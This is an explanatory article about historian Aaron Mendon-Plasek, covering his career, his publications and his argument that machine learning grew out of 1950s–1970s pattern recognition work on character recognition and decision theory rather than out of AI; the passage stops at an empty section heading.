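# Aaron Mendon-Plasek, historian of machine learning

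## Training, posts and field of study

Aaron Mendon-Plasek is a historian of science and technology at Purdue University in Indiana. He is best known for his account of the origins of machine learning, the family of methods by which a program improves at a task from data or feedback without a programmer writing out every rule. He argues that machine learning developed between the 1950s and the 1980s largely in pattern recognition, rather than starting as a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in pattern recognition, a field neighboring AI, built machines to sort images, sounds and other data into classes.

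His wider subject is quantification. Purdue University says he studies how people have used schemes of measuring and counting to imagine, implement and justify a social order. Machine learning is part of that subject because courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies now use it to make judgments about people. In his first book, still in progress and based on his dissertation, he asks how it became thinkable, and then "reasonable", to use learning machines for such judgments.

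### Education and posts

Mendon-Plasek earned two bachelor's degrees at Drake University, a BS in physics and astronomy and a BA in writing, then an MFA in writing at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and an MA in humanities and social thought at New York University. He then earned an MA, an MPhil and a PhD in history at Columbia University, completing the doctorate in 2022.

His adviser there was Matthew L. Jones, a historian of science who works on similar subjects. Jones has written about how scientists since the Second World War came to value prediction over explanation, and about the history of decision trees, programs that classify cases through a series of simple tests. Jones now teaches at Princeton. He and an English professor run a course there on data and culture that treats machine learning as a question of labor, knowledge and practice as well as technology, according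 to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI*. Mendon-Plasek has thanked Jones for advice at every stage of his research on the early 1950s. The two also shared a doctoral research grant, and the US National Science Foundation supported part of the archival work.

The Charles Babbage Institute, a center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, also supported him as its Tomash Fellow for 2020–2021. As part of the fellowship, he gave a public lecture online on May 5, 2021, while still a doctoral student. According to the abstract of that lecture, *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning* (2021), the research drew on thousands of published technical articles and original work in more than twelve archives.

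After Columbia he went to Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research center on law, technology and society. A University of Minnesota biography gives his titles there as Knight Digital Public Sphere Fellow and associate research scholar. While at Yale, he took a draft on the early 1950s, *Creativity in an irrational world of inexhaustible meaning*, to a working group of historians of science. In the abstract, he asked the group for comments, computational methods for tracing the networks of scientists, engineers and institutions in his story, and ways to reach general readers who wonder what present-day AI can and cannot do. He also hoped to connect the technical history to the making of social categories such as race and gender.

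By spring 2024 Mendon-Plasek was holding office hours at Purdue. He is an assistant professor in both History and Cornerstone. Purdue University's *College of Liberal Arts Directory* listed him under both in July 2026, and its *History Directory* still listed him as an assistant professor in August. The pairing is common among the college's junior faculty. Cornerstone is a teaching program that brings the liberal arts to students of science, engineering, health, agriculture and business (Mills, 2026, *Purdue embraces bold experiment in rethinking STEM education*). He remains an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project at Yale.

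His department has several other historians of computing. Ekaterina Babintseva studies Soviet and American teaching machines, and Zachary Loeb studies the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived.

### Publications and the change of name

Readers who look for his work need two names. He published first as Aaron Plasek, and ISERP's *Doctoral Dissertation Research*, a grant notice from Columbia's institute for social and economic research, uses that name too. Since 2020 his publications have appeared under Aaron Mendon-Plasek, so a search for either name alone will miss part of the record. The main items are these:

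- Papers of 2014 on computational literary study, the use of computers to analyze literary texts. His collaborator in this field was David L. Hoover, a scholar of English at New York University.
- An essay of 2016 in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, on how little historians had written about machine learning.
- *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020), a chapter in the collection *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*, on how researchers came to think that machines could learn to judge what matters in data. The chapter came out in December 2020, but his own later footnotes date the book 2021.
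- *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950–95* (2022), his Columbia dissertation.
- *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (2023), an article in *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science, on three attempts to make computers learn between 1950 and 1953. It belongs to an issue on the history of AI to which Babintseva also contributed.

This is a short list, and the later works overlap. The 2023 article is a heavily revised version of the dissertation's first chapter, and the book will build on the whole dissertation. Because the works develop the same argument, they don't independently confirm each other.

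In 2016 Mendon-Plasek called the historiography of machine learning "virtually nonexistent". *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a later essay addressed to machine learning researchers, quotes him and says this is no longer true, although its authors think researchers still neglect the history too often.

### Machine learning, pattern recognition and symbolic AI

An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer has written. This works for payroll, where someone can state the rules, but it works badly for handwriting, because nobody can list every shape that counts as a letter A. A learning program uses examples, or some signal of success and failure, to adjust its own settings until its answers improve.

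Pattern recognition, an active research field from the 1950s, included many problems like reading handwriting. Researchers wanted to spot missiles in the sky, pick out particle tracks in physics experiments and sort documents by subject. Their most common exercise was optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of printed or handwritten characters by machine. Mendon-Plasek points out that they framed all these seemingly unrelated tasks as deciding which of a limited number of classes a messy input belonged to. They considered a machine successful if it kept classifying reliably when given inputs its builders had not foreseen.

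Symbolic AI, by contrast, relied on explicit rules, logic and search. Its showpiece in the mid-1950s was the Logic Theory Machine, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in formal logic. Such a program starts with accepted statements and searches for a chain of permitted steps that leads to a goal. This requires an exact statement of the problem. Mendon-Plasek, citing the historian Hunter Heyck, notes that Simon looked for problems he could describe without ambiguity. Chess and mathematical proof were good candidates, but handwriting was not, because no one can derive from axioms that a particular scrawl is an A.

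Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on neural networks (learning programs loosely modeled on nerve cells), also draws a similar line in the *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, excerpted by The Living Library. He places neural networks closer to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, than to what people traditionally called AI. He bases this on the descent of mathematical ideas, which he traces as far back as the chain rule of calculus in 1676, whereas Mendon-Plasek studies groups of researchers, what they wanted and how they judged machines. Their agreement gives the boundary some support, but Schmidhuber's history cannot establish what pattern recognition researchers believed they were doing.

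Textbooks divide learning programs by the kind of examples they use. Supervised learning uses correctly labeled examples, and unsupervised learning uses unlabeled ones. An invented example with six scanned capital letters, three As and three Os, shows the difference. Each letter's score is its width a quarter of the way down from the top divided by its width a quarter of the way up from the bottom. An A is narrower near the top than near the bottom, so the As might score 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. An O is about equally wide at both heights, so the Os might score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

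In supervised learning, the program receives each score with the name of the letter. It looks for a cutoff that separates the As from the Os and could settle on 0.65, halfway between the highest A and the lowest O. It would then classify a new letter that scores 0.5 as an A. In unsupervised learning, the program receives the same six numbers without the names. It can find that the numbers fall into two clumps, but someone still has to say which clump holds the As. If the measurements had included ink thickness, the program could just as easily have separated bold letters from light ones, because nothing in the numbers makes the alphabet the right way to divide them. In supervised learning, a person has already chosen that division by supplying the labels.

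Mendon-Plasek thinks historians most need to explain why researchers in the 1960s settled on this division between the two methods and why it lasted, which a textbook definition of the methods leaves out. He calls this kind of inquiry a genealogy. Historians took the term from Friedrich Nietzsche, mostly through Michel Foucault, and use it for a history that shows how something people now treat as obvious arose from particular choices and circumstances, and so could have turned out differently.

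Practitioners usually tell the history of machine learning differently. Tom Mitchell (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began his talk *The History of Machine Learning* with philosophers who asked whether anyone can form correct general laws from particular examples. He then covered the many approaches of the 1980s and the arrival of statistics and probability in the 1990s and early 2000s, and ended with the algorithms behind today's AI economy. This is a good way to learn where the methods came from, but it is less useful for learning why a given community found a method convincing or what its members would have accepted as a failure.

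Genealogy can show that a practice grew out of accident and local need, but not that the practice is wrong, and this limit matters for everything Mendon-Plasek writes. A method with a haphazard past may still work very well. The history can remove one bad argument for the method, that things had to be this way, and recover the conditions under which its first users trusted it.

### The origin story he disputes

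The familiar history of AI begins in 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer research project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The meeting took place in 1956, and McCarthy's phrase became the name of a field. In this account, researchers first tried to capture reasoning in rules. Machine learning, one branch of AI, became prominent later and outgrew the other branches once data and computing power were plentiful. The 2020 chapter opens with a version of this view, in which machine learning is a subfield of AI that dates from the late twentieth or early twenty-first century and borrowed techniques from statistics, cybernetics and other disciplines.

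Universities and companies now treat machine learning as part of AI, and Mendon-Plasek agrees that it took on that position in the late 1980s, through what he calls a "rebranding". He disputes that it was part of AI in the three decades before that. Researchers were already using the term "machine learning" in print in 1953, two years before the Dartmouth proposal. In his 2021 lecture, he also cited Newell's 1982 remark that by 1955 the machine learning researchers had already split off from the people who "became the AI community". Newell was one of the founders of symbolic AI, so he knew who had belonged to it. But he was looking back over twenty-seven years, and people tend to remember a field's early boundaries as sharper than they were.

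The historian Jonnie Penn, whom Mendon-Plasek cites, argues that people attached the label AI to the Logic Theory Machine, a symbolic program, only after the fact. If Penn is right, the name "artificial intelligence" is a poor guide to who was doing what in the mid-1950s, whether in symbolic research or outside it.

Dates alone cannot settle the disagreement, because an early use of a phrase does not prove that a field existed. Mendon-Plasek also has to show that the people who used the phrase shared problems and standards, and that later researchers took these up. Nor were the groups separate. By his own account, researchers in AI, cybernetics and pattern recognition went to many of the same conferences and read each other's papers through the 1950s. He claims that they wanted different things from their machines, and he has to support this with what they built and how they justified it.

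## From computational literary study to the history of machine learning, 2014 to 2019

Before he turned to history, Mendon-Plasek studied how computers can help people read literature. In July 2014, while at New York University, he had two papers at Digital Humanities 2014, a conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. Both are about how far readers can trust a computer's result about a text without knowing how the method works or when it fails, and neither is about machine learning.

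### Counting words in *The Waves*

In the longer paper, he and Hoover re-examined an experiment by the literary scholar Stephen Ramsay, who had used a computer to study Virginia Woolf's novel *The Waves* in his 2011 book *Reading Machines*. The novel consists mostly of monologues by six friends, three men (Bernard, Louis and Neville) and three women (Jinny, Rhoda and Susan). Critics disagree about whether the six have distinct voices, and some see a divide between the men and the women.

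Ramsay treated each character's monologues as one document and scored the words with tf-idf, which stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Many search engines use some version of this score, which is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. The simplest version is:

score = tf × (N ÷ df)

Here tf is the number of times a character uses the word, N is the number of characters (six), and df is the number of characters who use the word. The formula multiplies Louis's count by six if only he uses a word, and by one if all the characters use it.

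Ramsay explained that he had used a fuller formula with a logarithm, and that the changes only made the numbers easier to work with. In *Making Waves*, a companion paper at the same conference, Hoover found that Ramsay's published scores fit yet another version, (1 + ln tf) × ln(N ÷ df), where ln is the natural logarithm. The choice of formula can change which word ranks higher. By Ramsay's counts, Louis says "beast" 6 times and no other character says it. He says "accent" 13 times, and one other character also uses it. The simple formula gives "accent" 39 points and "beast" 36, but the formula Ramsay used gives "beast" 5.0 and "accent" 3.9. Still, when Hoover tried four versions of tf-idf, 20 of the 25 most characteristic words stayed the same.

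Ramsay also explored gender by listing the words that all three men use and no woman does, and the words that all three women use and no man does. He found 90 men-only words, including "church", "office", "power" and "king", and 14 women-only words, including "shoes", "stockings" and "wash".

In *Starting the Conversation*, Plasek and Hoover tried to reproduce Ramsay's lists and found 117 men-only words and 10 women-only words. Most of the difference came from the novel's long last chapter, which is entirely in Bernard's voice. Ramsay had left it out without saying so in his book. They thought the omission was reasonable, and he confirmed by email that he should have mentioned it. A few smaller mismatches remained. For example, Ramsay counted "banker" and "Brisbane" as men-only words, but Neville and Bernard say them only when they imagine Louis speaking, so a researcher has to decide whose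 words they are before a computer can count them.

The amount of text was a bigger problem. Even without the last chapter, the men speak about 35,000 words and the women about 20,000. People who talk longer use more distinct words, so three people who talk a lot will usually share more words than three who talk less. They also have more chances to say a word that would otherwise appear only in the women's monologues. Including the last chapter shows this effect, since it lengthens the men's list and shortens the women's.

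To give the characters equal shares, the two researchers shuffled the lines of each character's monologues and kept 6,067 words from each, the length of Susan's, which are the shortest. The difference in the counts almost disappeared:

| Text analyzed | Men-only words | Women-only words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ramsay's lists, without the last chapter | 90 | 14 |
| Plasek and Hoover, with the last chapter | 117 | 10 |
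| Plasek and Hoover, 6,067 words per character | 29 | 31 |

Ramsay's ratio of more than six to one therefore came mainly from the length of the monologues. But the nearly equal counts don't show that Woolf's men and women speak alike. No word on the new lists occurs more than four times, and the men use some of the "women-only" words in passages that the researchers cut. A different shuffle would have produced somewhat different lists. Plasek and Hoover warned against reading too much into the lists and questioned whether tf-idf suited the task.

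Ramsay, however, believed that literary critics should open new discussions of a book instead of trying to settle what it means, and that computers could help by rearranging a text to make it unfamiliar. Here he drew on the critic Jerome McGann, who held that every interpretation deliberately deforms the work it describes. Ramsay also wrote that his algorithm had no more claim to truth than any ordinary way of reading. He had not set out to measure a gender gap, and in his view a lopsided word list is useful if it gets people talking about gender in the novel.

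Plasek and Hoover agreed that an algorithm only begins an argument, but replied that people who discuss a deformed text need to know how it was deformed. Otherwise, critics could end up explaining a difference between men and women that comes from the length of the speeches. Plasek and Hoover wanted researchers to describe their procedures carefully enough for others to reproduce the results, and wanted the field to recheck old results more often. They also thought that writing instructions for a computer could expose assumptions a critic had not noticed, such as whether a quotation belongs to the character who speaks it. Their criticism is fair even by Ramsay's standards, because he too wanted critics to be open about their methods.

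Hoover (2016) made a stronger claim than the joint paper in a chapter based partly on it, *Argument, Evidence, and the Limits of Digital Literary Studies*. He argued that a computer can help settle whether the six voices differ, and tested whether a sample of one character's speech would group with the rest of it. The most characteristic words by tf-idf grouped correctly for Bernard and Louis but not for Neville and Rhoda, and Jinny and Susan had too little text to test. Plain word frequencies grouped all four testable characters correctly in many of his analyses. Hoover concluded that the voices are distinct, and that the characters differ from one another more clearly than the men differ from the women.

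### When a test cannot tell two authors apart

Mendon-Plasek's solo paper concerns authorship attribution, the use of statistics to work out who wrote a text. In 2003, Harold Somers and Fiona Tweedie ran several attribution tests on Lewis Carroll's *Alice in Wonderland* and on *Alice through the Needle's Eye*, a pastiche by Gilbert Adair, along with other texts for comparison. They asked whether a vocabulary test that fails to assign the original and the pastiche to different authors shows that the pastiche is good or that the test is faulty.

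Plasek argued in *Incommensurability?* that they had combined two separate questions. Whether a test can identify authors has a right answer, because a particular person (usually only one) wrote the book, whatever method a researcher uses to find out. Whether a pastiche is good depends on what a pastiche is and what readers look for in it, so critics can reasonably give different answers.

The two questions also depend on different features of the writing. Attribution works best with habits that authors do not control, because these should change least from one book to another. A pastiche succeeds through features that the imitator copies on purpose and that readers recognize. Adair could have copied Carroll's humor perfectly while still using "but" and "of" at his own usual rate. A good test would then separate the two authors even though the pastiche was excellent. A clumsy imitation could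 also happen to match Carroll's rates for common words, and the test would then fail to separate them. A test result alone is therefore weak evidence of the imitation's quality.

Plasek complained more broadly that researchers had no theory to explain why a test works on some texts and fails on others. Somers and Tweedie reported what happened with their own set of books, but their results gave no basis for predicting what would happen with another author and another imitator. Plasek thought the field had put far too little effort into cataloging the ways its methods could fail.

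He also claimed that authorship and style are always connected. The Renaissance scholar Erasmus used a judgment of style to decide authorship when he rejected a letter attributed to St. Jerome because it lacked the quality of mind he found in Jerome's writing. Modern tests face a related problem when differences of genre obscure differences between authors. He argued that when researchers seem to have separated authorship from style, they did so before testing, when they chose the texts. For instance, if they compare only novels of the same kind, genre can't interfere much.

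This is a useful warning, but "always" is hard to test, because he can answer any case in which authorship and style diverge by saying that the choice of texts made it possible. The paper doesn't supply the missing theory either. It proposes sorting the possible explanations with a scheme from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's work on causation, and concedes that this might require literary categories that no computer could identify in a finite number of steps.

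A practical alternative to a theory of failure is to run a test on many books whose authors are known and count the mistakes. This works as long as the new books resemble the old ones, and deciding whether they do brings back part of the problem Mendon-Plasek described. He later wrote about a comparable difficulty in the 1960s, when researchers struggled to evaluate and compare machines that read characters.

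### The 2016 essay and the call for histories of datasets

He began his doctorate at Columbia in 2015 and in October 2016 published a short essay from his early research there, *On the Cruelty of Really Writing a History of Machine Learning* (Plasek, 2016). In it, he turned from the procedures researchers apply to data to the data themselves, and called on historians to take machine learning seriously as a subject and to investigate how people build, maintain, use and distribute its datasets.

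In the essay, Mendon-Plasek blamed part of the neglect on historians' focus on artificial intelligence, a concept he considered ill-defined. Large collections of labeled examples are central to machine learning, but a program that proves theorems from rules doesn't need them. Historians who treated machine learning as one more approach to AI could therefore overlook the people who collected the examples and chose the labels. He wanted "histories of datasets" partly because they would help people see how training data pass on and reinforce bias.

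Suppose a company trains a program on ten years of its managers' hiring decisions, with every past applicant marked "hired" or "rejected". If the managers often turned down qualified women, the program can learn to do the same. Testing it on more of the company's records may not reveal the problem, because the program scores well whenever it agrees with the managers. A historian could find out who made the decisions, what instructions they had and which applicants never entered the records. This would explain where a bias came from and why the test missed it, but someone would still have to measure how much the bias changes the program's decisions.

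Other scholars have since taken up this kind of work. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) set out a plan to study the origins of benchmark datasets, the shared collections that researchers use to compare their systems. It proposed interviewing the people who created and worked on the datasets, and tracing the citations and institutions that made some of them authoritative. Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2021) published a critical history of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*. They noted that earlier critics had mostly examined the contents of datasets, such as the shortage of images of minority groups, and had paid less attention to the values and assumptions behind them. Both projects use genealogy, as Mendon-Plasek does, and both fit what he had asked for, although this doesn't show that his essay prompted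 them.

### Was there really no history of machine learning?

The essay's best-known claim is that historical writing on machine learning was "virtually nonexistent". Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, cited it in a footnote on how few such histories there were. Jones was Mendon-Plasek's doctoral adviser, so the citation is not an independent check on the claim.

Jones's own article helped fill the gap. He described, for example, engineers at Philco, a Ford-owned company, who worked on automatically recognizing features in photographs for the US Army in the early 1960s. By the end of that decade, he found, most pattern recognition researchers cared little whether neural networks worked like the human mind, as long as they made good predictions. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, these researchers saw themselves as distant from symbolic AI and academic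 statistics, even though they borrowed heavily from both.

The fullest response comes from two machine learning practitioners, Michał Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Marco Loog, who think Mendon-Plasek's description no longer holds. Their evidence is the more than 40 works on the history of machine learning that they found for *The Missing Interdiscipline* by searching the web and publication databases and following up references. They sorted these works into six groups: popular histories, reflective essays by practitioners, literature surveys, statistical studies of the field's development, philosophical histories, and social and political histories.

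Judging by their survey, "virtually nonexistent" was close to the truth in 2016 for research by professional historians and sociologists, but an exaggeration if it included the histories that practitioners had written about their own field. More than a dozen of the works they list had already appeared by then, including Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI and a 1998 collection of interviews with neural network researchers, and many of these were by practitioners. In the social and political group, written mostly by historians, sociologists and ethicists, they found only one work from before 2012, Mikel Olazaran's 1996 paper about an influential book on the limits of early neural networks.

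Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog blame the weaknesses of this literature mainly on a lack of communication between practitioners and historians. They consider much of what practitioners write biased or limited in scope, because the writers have no training in historical methods and often describe events they took part in. They think historians and philosophers write more critically, but that their work rarely reaches practitioners, who see little in it that they can use. They suggest history tracks at machine learning conferences, funding for historians and basic historical training for researchers.

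They also agree with him that historians should study machine learning under its own name. To show why datasets need histories, they point out that ImageNet once included pictures of real people under labels such as "bad person" and "hypocrite". The pictures stayed public for a long time, but according to *The Missing Interdiscipline*, leading image-recognition systems were not trained on those categories. The example is therefore clearer evidence of prejudice in a dataset than of a program passing that prejudice on.

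### The research grant and the 2019 workshop

Mendon-Plasek and Jones shared a doctoral research grant of $26,163. The project description published by ISERP lists areas where machine learning is used to make "high-stakes" judgments, from criminal justice to the drawing of congressional districts. According to the description, an emphasis on prediction, with too little attention to how people created the datasets, has led to systems that single out vulnerable groups for harmful decisions and make unfair treatment harder to protest. The project started from this claim, but the short description gives no cases or figures to support it.

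He planned to explain how this situation arose by tracing what researchers, funding agencies and people without technical training had expected learning machines to achieve. He also wanted to learn how the equipment available at the time shaped researchers' theories, and to recover the work of women and men whom earlier histories had left out. Finally, he aimed to develop a quantitative method for showing how new ideas in one discipline depend on networks that cross several others.

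The project originally covered 1948 to 2017. By June 2020, the planned end date had moved to 2010, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Plasek Awarded Tomash Fellowship*. The resulting dissertation, Mendon-Plasek's *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995* (2022), ends even earlier, so it can address the origins of today's high-stakes systems more directly than their recent use.

On May 23 and 24, 2019, he presented some of this research at a Columbia workshop he organized with Jones, Penn and the historian Stephanie Dick. In the program, *Towards a History of Artificial Intelligence* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2019), the organizers wrote that AI and machine learning since the Second World War had no thorough professional history. They thought the subject was too large for one scholar and hoped to build a fuller account together, with more attention to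 work outside Britain and the United States. One speaker discussed Korean language and AI researchers in the late 1980s, and another discussed competitions based on ImageNet.

Mendon-Plasek spoke on the first evening, in a panel called "Whose Intelligence?" about what histories of AI had left out. His talk, "A programme which provides for the transformation of its own order", was about early machine learning and how people used it to frame social questions. Michael Castelle, who spoke the next day about the ideas of utility, loss and cost behind neural networks, later co-edited the book that contains Mendon-Plasek's 2020 chapter.

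## The 2020 chapter: how machines were taught to judge what matters

In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek asks why researchers came to think that a machine could, and should, learn to judge what matters in data. His answer centers on optical character recognition, the problem on which pattern recognition researchers learned and exchanged their methods from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. He argues that the habits they formed in this work later made it seem reasonable to let machines make decisions about people.

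### Telling A from O

His main early example comes from a conference session on learning machines in March 1955. Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wanted a computer to recognize block capitals however someone drew them. They had started the project there in lunch-hour and after-hours meetings. *Pattern Recognition and Modern Computers* (Selfridge, 1955) proposed reducing each image to a few numbers instead of storing a template for every possible A.

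The image was a grid of 90 by 90 cells, each black or white, and the computer applied a sequence of simple operations to it. In the averaging operation, it counted the black cells in the 5-by-5 square around each cell, and made that cell black in a new image if the count reached a threshold, such as 5. This erased lone black specks, which had a count of 1, and filled one-cell holes in thick strokes, which had a count of 24. A second operation kept only the cells near edges and corners. Finally, the computer counted the separate blobs that remained. After one round of averaging and two of edge-finding, a square left four blobs, one for each corner, which distinguished it from a triangle.

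Selfridge planned to have the computer find useful sequences for itself:

1. The computer picks a few short sequences of operations at random.
2. A person feeds it images of As and Os and tells it which letter each one is.
3. For each sequence, the computer records which blob counts occur for each letter.
4. It keeps the sequences whose counts differ consistently between the letters and discards the rest.
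5. It builds new sequences that resemble the successful ones, and tests those.

He didn't claim that this was a very good method, only that it should work better than ignoring which sequences had already succeeded.

Three terms describe the scheme. A feature is something the computer measures in an image, such as the blob count after a particular sequence. A configuration is any image, however messy. An equivalence class is the set of all configurations that lead to the same answer, so "the letter A" meant every image this machine sorted with the As. The images did not need to share any single property, and no ideal A defined the class. Mendon-Plasek stresses that researchers had to adjust the parts together, because they could judge a feature only by how well it separated the classes and knew the classes only through features of the examples they had.

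A machine like this depends heavily on its examples, and a different set of As could lead it to different, even contradictory, features. Selfridge did not consider this a defect, because he thought people learned the same way. He showed his audience the words "THE CAT" with an identical shape in the middle of each, which readers take for an H in the first and an A in the second. He argued that readers use context to identify the letter, and that they know the context from experience. If people have only experience to go on, a machine that learns only from labeled examples lacks nothing essential. Its sensitivity to those examples also lets it detect differences that no programmer has listed.

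Mendon-Plasek uses two terms for what these researchers wanted. Contextual significance is what matters in data for a given task, and it can change with the setting, as the reading of the shape in "THE CAT" does. Contextual robustness means that categories learned from past examples still give correct answers for new data, including data nobody foresaw. Having both is hard because a machine that fits one setting closely may fail in another.

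He also writes that Selfridge made experience the sole source of contextual significance. That is a fair account of Selfridge's theory, but people made some of the judgments about what matters before they gave the machine any letters. Dinneen wrote that, at this stage, the designer decided what belonged to each class. Selfridge listed in advance the variations that should not matter, such as size, position and thickness, and his group chose the operations for particular jobs. These choices limited what the machine could learn. Because the operations largely ignored direction, it could never tell a C from a U, which is roughly a C turned on its side.

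The 1955 session also complicates the boundary between pattern recognition and symbolic AI. Newell described a chess machine that would work through goals and rules of thumb, and Mendon-Plasek sees two styles of research already at work. But Selfridge treated the problems as related. He presented chess as a harder case of pattern recognition, in which a machine would distinguish positions where White can force a win from all others.

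### Patterns for a particular user

The British physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay, whose earlier theory of artefacts appears in Mendon-Plasek's 2023 article, explained most clearly how patterns depend on purpose. He wrote of a "pattern-for-an-agent" and argued that a recognition problem is ill-defined until someone specifies who will use the result and what they can do with it.

A postal clerk sorting mail should treat a handwritten 7 with a bar through it exactly like a 7 without one, but a detective who wants to know who wrote a ransom note may care about the bar more than anything else. They need different classes for the same marks. MacKay added that patterns are relative without being subjective, since there are right and wrong answers once the purpose is fixed.

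Mendon-Plasek argues that mid-century researchers considered this narrowness a virtue. They trusted a machine because it had done one well-defined job repeatedly, and neither mathematical proof nor a huge dataset could replace that record. He warns about present-day systems on this basis. When people reuse a pattern outside the setting it was made for, the old record no longer supports it. The result can be false generalizations, and unjust decisions when the system helps to judge members of historically marginalized groups.

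### Scores that could not be compared

By the 1960s, researchers had built many prototypes but had no good way to rank them. Mendon-Plasek calls this the first of two crises, and his best evidence is the work of John Munson at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the US Army and Navy funded. Programmers there wrote Fortran, a programming language, by hand on coding sheets, and Munson's group wanted a computer to read the sheets directly.

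A television camera turned each character into a grid of 24 by 24 cells. The group developed its system with three alphabets from each of 12 writers, then tested it on four other writers. It classified 80% of the characters correctly. Munson thought this could rise to 85%, or perhaps 90% at best. He hoped a later system that combined several methods would classify 90% or more of individual characters correctly, and 99% once the computer also used the rules of Fortran to correct unlikely readings.

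These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to run the program. Suppose each line has 20 characters and errors are independent. At 80% accuracy, only about 1% of lines would have no mistakes, compared with about 12% at 90% accuracy and 82% at 99%.

Munson doubted that such scores meant much outside the project that produced them. He divided the work into five stages: preparing the data, getting it into the machine, cleaning up the images, classifying the characters and using context to correct them. Changing one stage changed what the others had to do. RAND's GRAIL system recognized about 90–95% of characters, but it followed the user's pen strokes as they happened, while Munson's computer had only the finished marks, so RAND's higher score doesn't show that its classifier was better. Even when two groups worked on the same letters, a feature that indicated an A in one dataset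 could count against an A in the other. Few sponsors paid for a common test.

Shared benchmarks later made comparison much easier. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of benchmarking in AI, these benchmarks gave researchers clear signals of progress but discouraged them from exploring other approaches.

The second crisis was about the field's identity. Many people regarded pattern recognition as applied engineering, so it did little for a scientist's career, and funding was often tied to a particular military problem. Researchers who wanted their own conferences, jobs and funding had to explain how they differed from statisticians, cyberneticists and people in AI. At a workshop in 1966, Louis Fein told them that the most secure knowledge in a science is knowledge of what it cannot do, citing the second law of thermodynamics. Pattern recognition had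 nothing similar. The first crisis made the second worse, because without fair comparisons nobody could tell general results from quirks of one laboratory's data.

### Chow and the cost of a mistake

Theorists looked for a common measure in statistical decision theory, much of which came from Abraham Wald, who taught at Columbia until his death in 1950. Wald treated statistical decisions as a game in which Nature chooses the true state of the world and an experimenter chooses a rule for acting on observations. He considered it reasonable for an experimenter who doesn't know Nature's choice to plan for the worst, though he did not think Nature was really an opponent.

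In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation applied decision theory to OCR. He pointed out that some errors do more harm than others. For example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9, presumably because a stray asterisk among figures is easy to notice. Chow therefore replaced the goal of fewest errors with the goal of least expected loss. His method uses a loss function, which assigns a numerical cost to each possible decision in each possible true situation. In modern notation, the expected loss is:

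R(a|x) = Σₖ L(a,k) P(k|x)

Here x is the mark on the paper, a is the machine's decision and k is the character the writer intended. L(a,k) is the loss from decision a when the true character is k, and P(k|x) is the probability of k given the mark. The formula multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results.

In an invented example, a smudged mark is a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 9 with probability 0.45. The penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 10 for a misreading, and 1 for refusing to read the mark and sending the form to a clerk.

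| Decision | Cost if it is a 4 | Cost if it is a 9 | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read as 4 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Read as 9 | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The machine should answer "4" if the only goal is to name the character with the fewest errors, but it should refuse if the goal is the least expected loss. With these costs, it should refuse every mark whose most likely reading has a probability below 0.9. If the clerk's time were more expensive, so that a refusal cost 5, "4" would be the best answer even though the mark and the probabilities are the same. The costs depend on who uses the machine and for what, much as MacKay's patterns do.

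Chow's method could also predict how a reading machine's performance would decline as the print got worse. But it required probabilities that were hard to measure on real machines, and it didn't specify which features to use. Mendon-Plasek thinks this omission helped the method spread, since groups with very different features and learning procedures could adopt it. The method also left out much of what had interested Selfridge. Decision theory could determine what to do with measurements once someone had chosen them, but people still chose them largely by intuition and trial and error.

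### How supervised and unsupervised learning got their names

In 1962, N. Abramson and D. Braverman showed how a machine could use earlier observations to learn the statistical characteristics of each class, and then use these to classify new cases as well as possible. According to Mendon-Plasek, their paper contained everything in supervised learning except the word "supervised". By 1964, researchers were contrasting a supervised problem with a "nonsupervised" one. Richard Duda and Peter Hart gave supervised and unsupervised learning a chapter each in their 1973 textbook, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*. The related metaphor of learning with or without a teacher was older; Alan Turing had used it in 1948.

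Mendon-Plasek argues that this pair of terms helped to resolve both crises. It gave researchers who worked on letters, speech or radar the same way to state a problem, and it gave teachers course material. His case is stronger for the second crisis than for the first. By his own account, many engineers ignored the theory until the early 1970s. Builders whose machines read 99% of the letters in their own data saw little use for theorems. Calling Munson's system supervised would not have made his 80% comparable with anyone else's score. Even Duda and Hart complained that the field's diversity made it hard to write a textbook, and that attempts to find a general way of turning the world into numbers had mostly failed.

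The terms may also have lasted largely because researchers either have labels for their examples or they don't, and labels cost money. This simpler reason can't explain why the distinction became the main way to organize the field, which is what Mendon-Plasek wants to know.

In 1971, the Russian scientist Alexander Lerner wrote that learning had become a matter of minimizing a loss function and was no longer a mystery of living beings. He then asked what was left for theorists of pattern recognition to discover.

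### What the customers wanted

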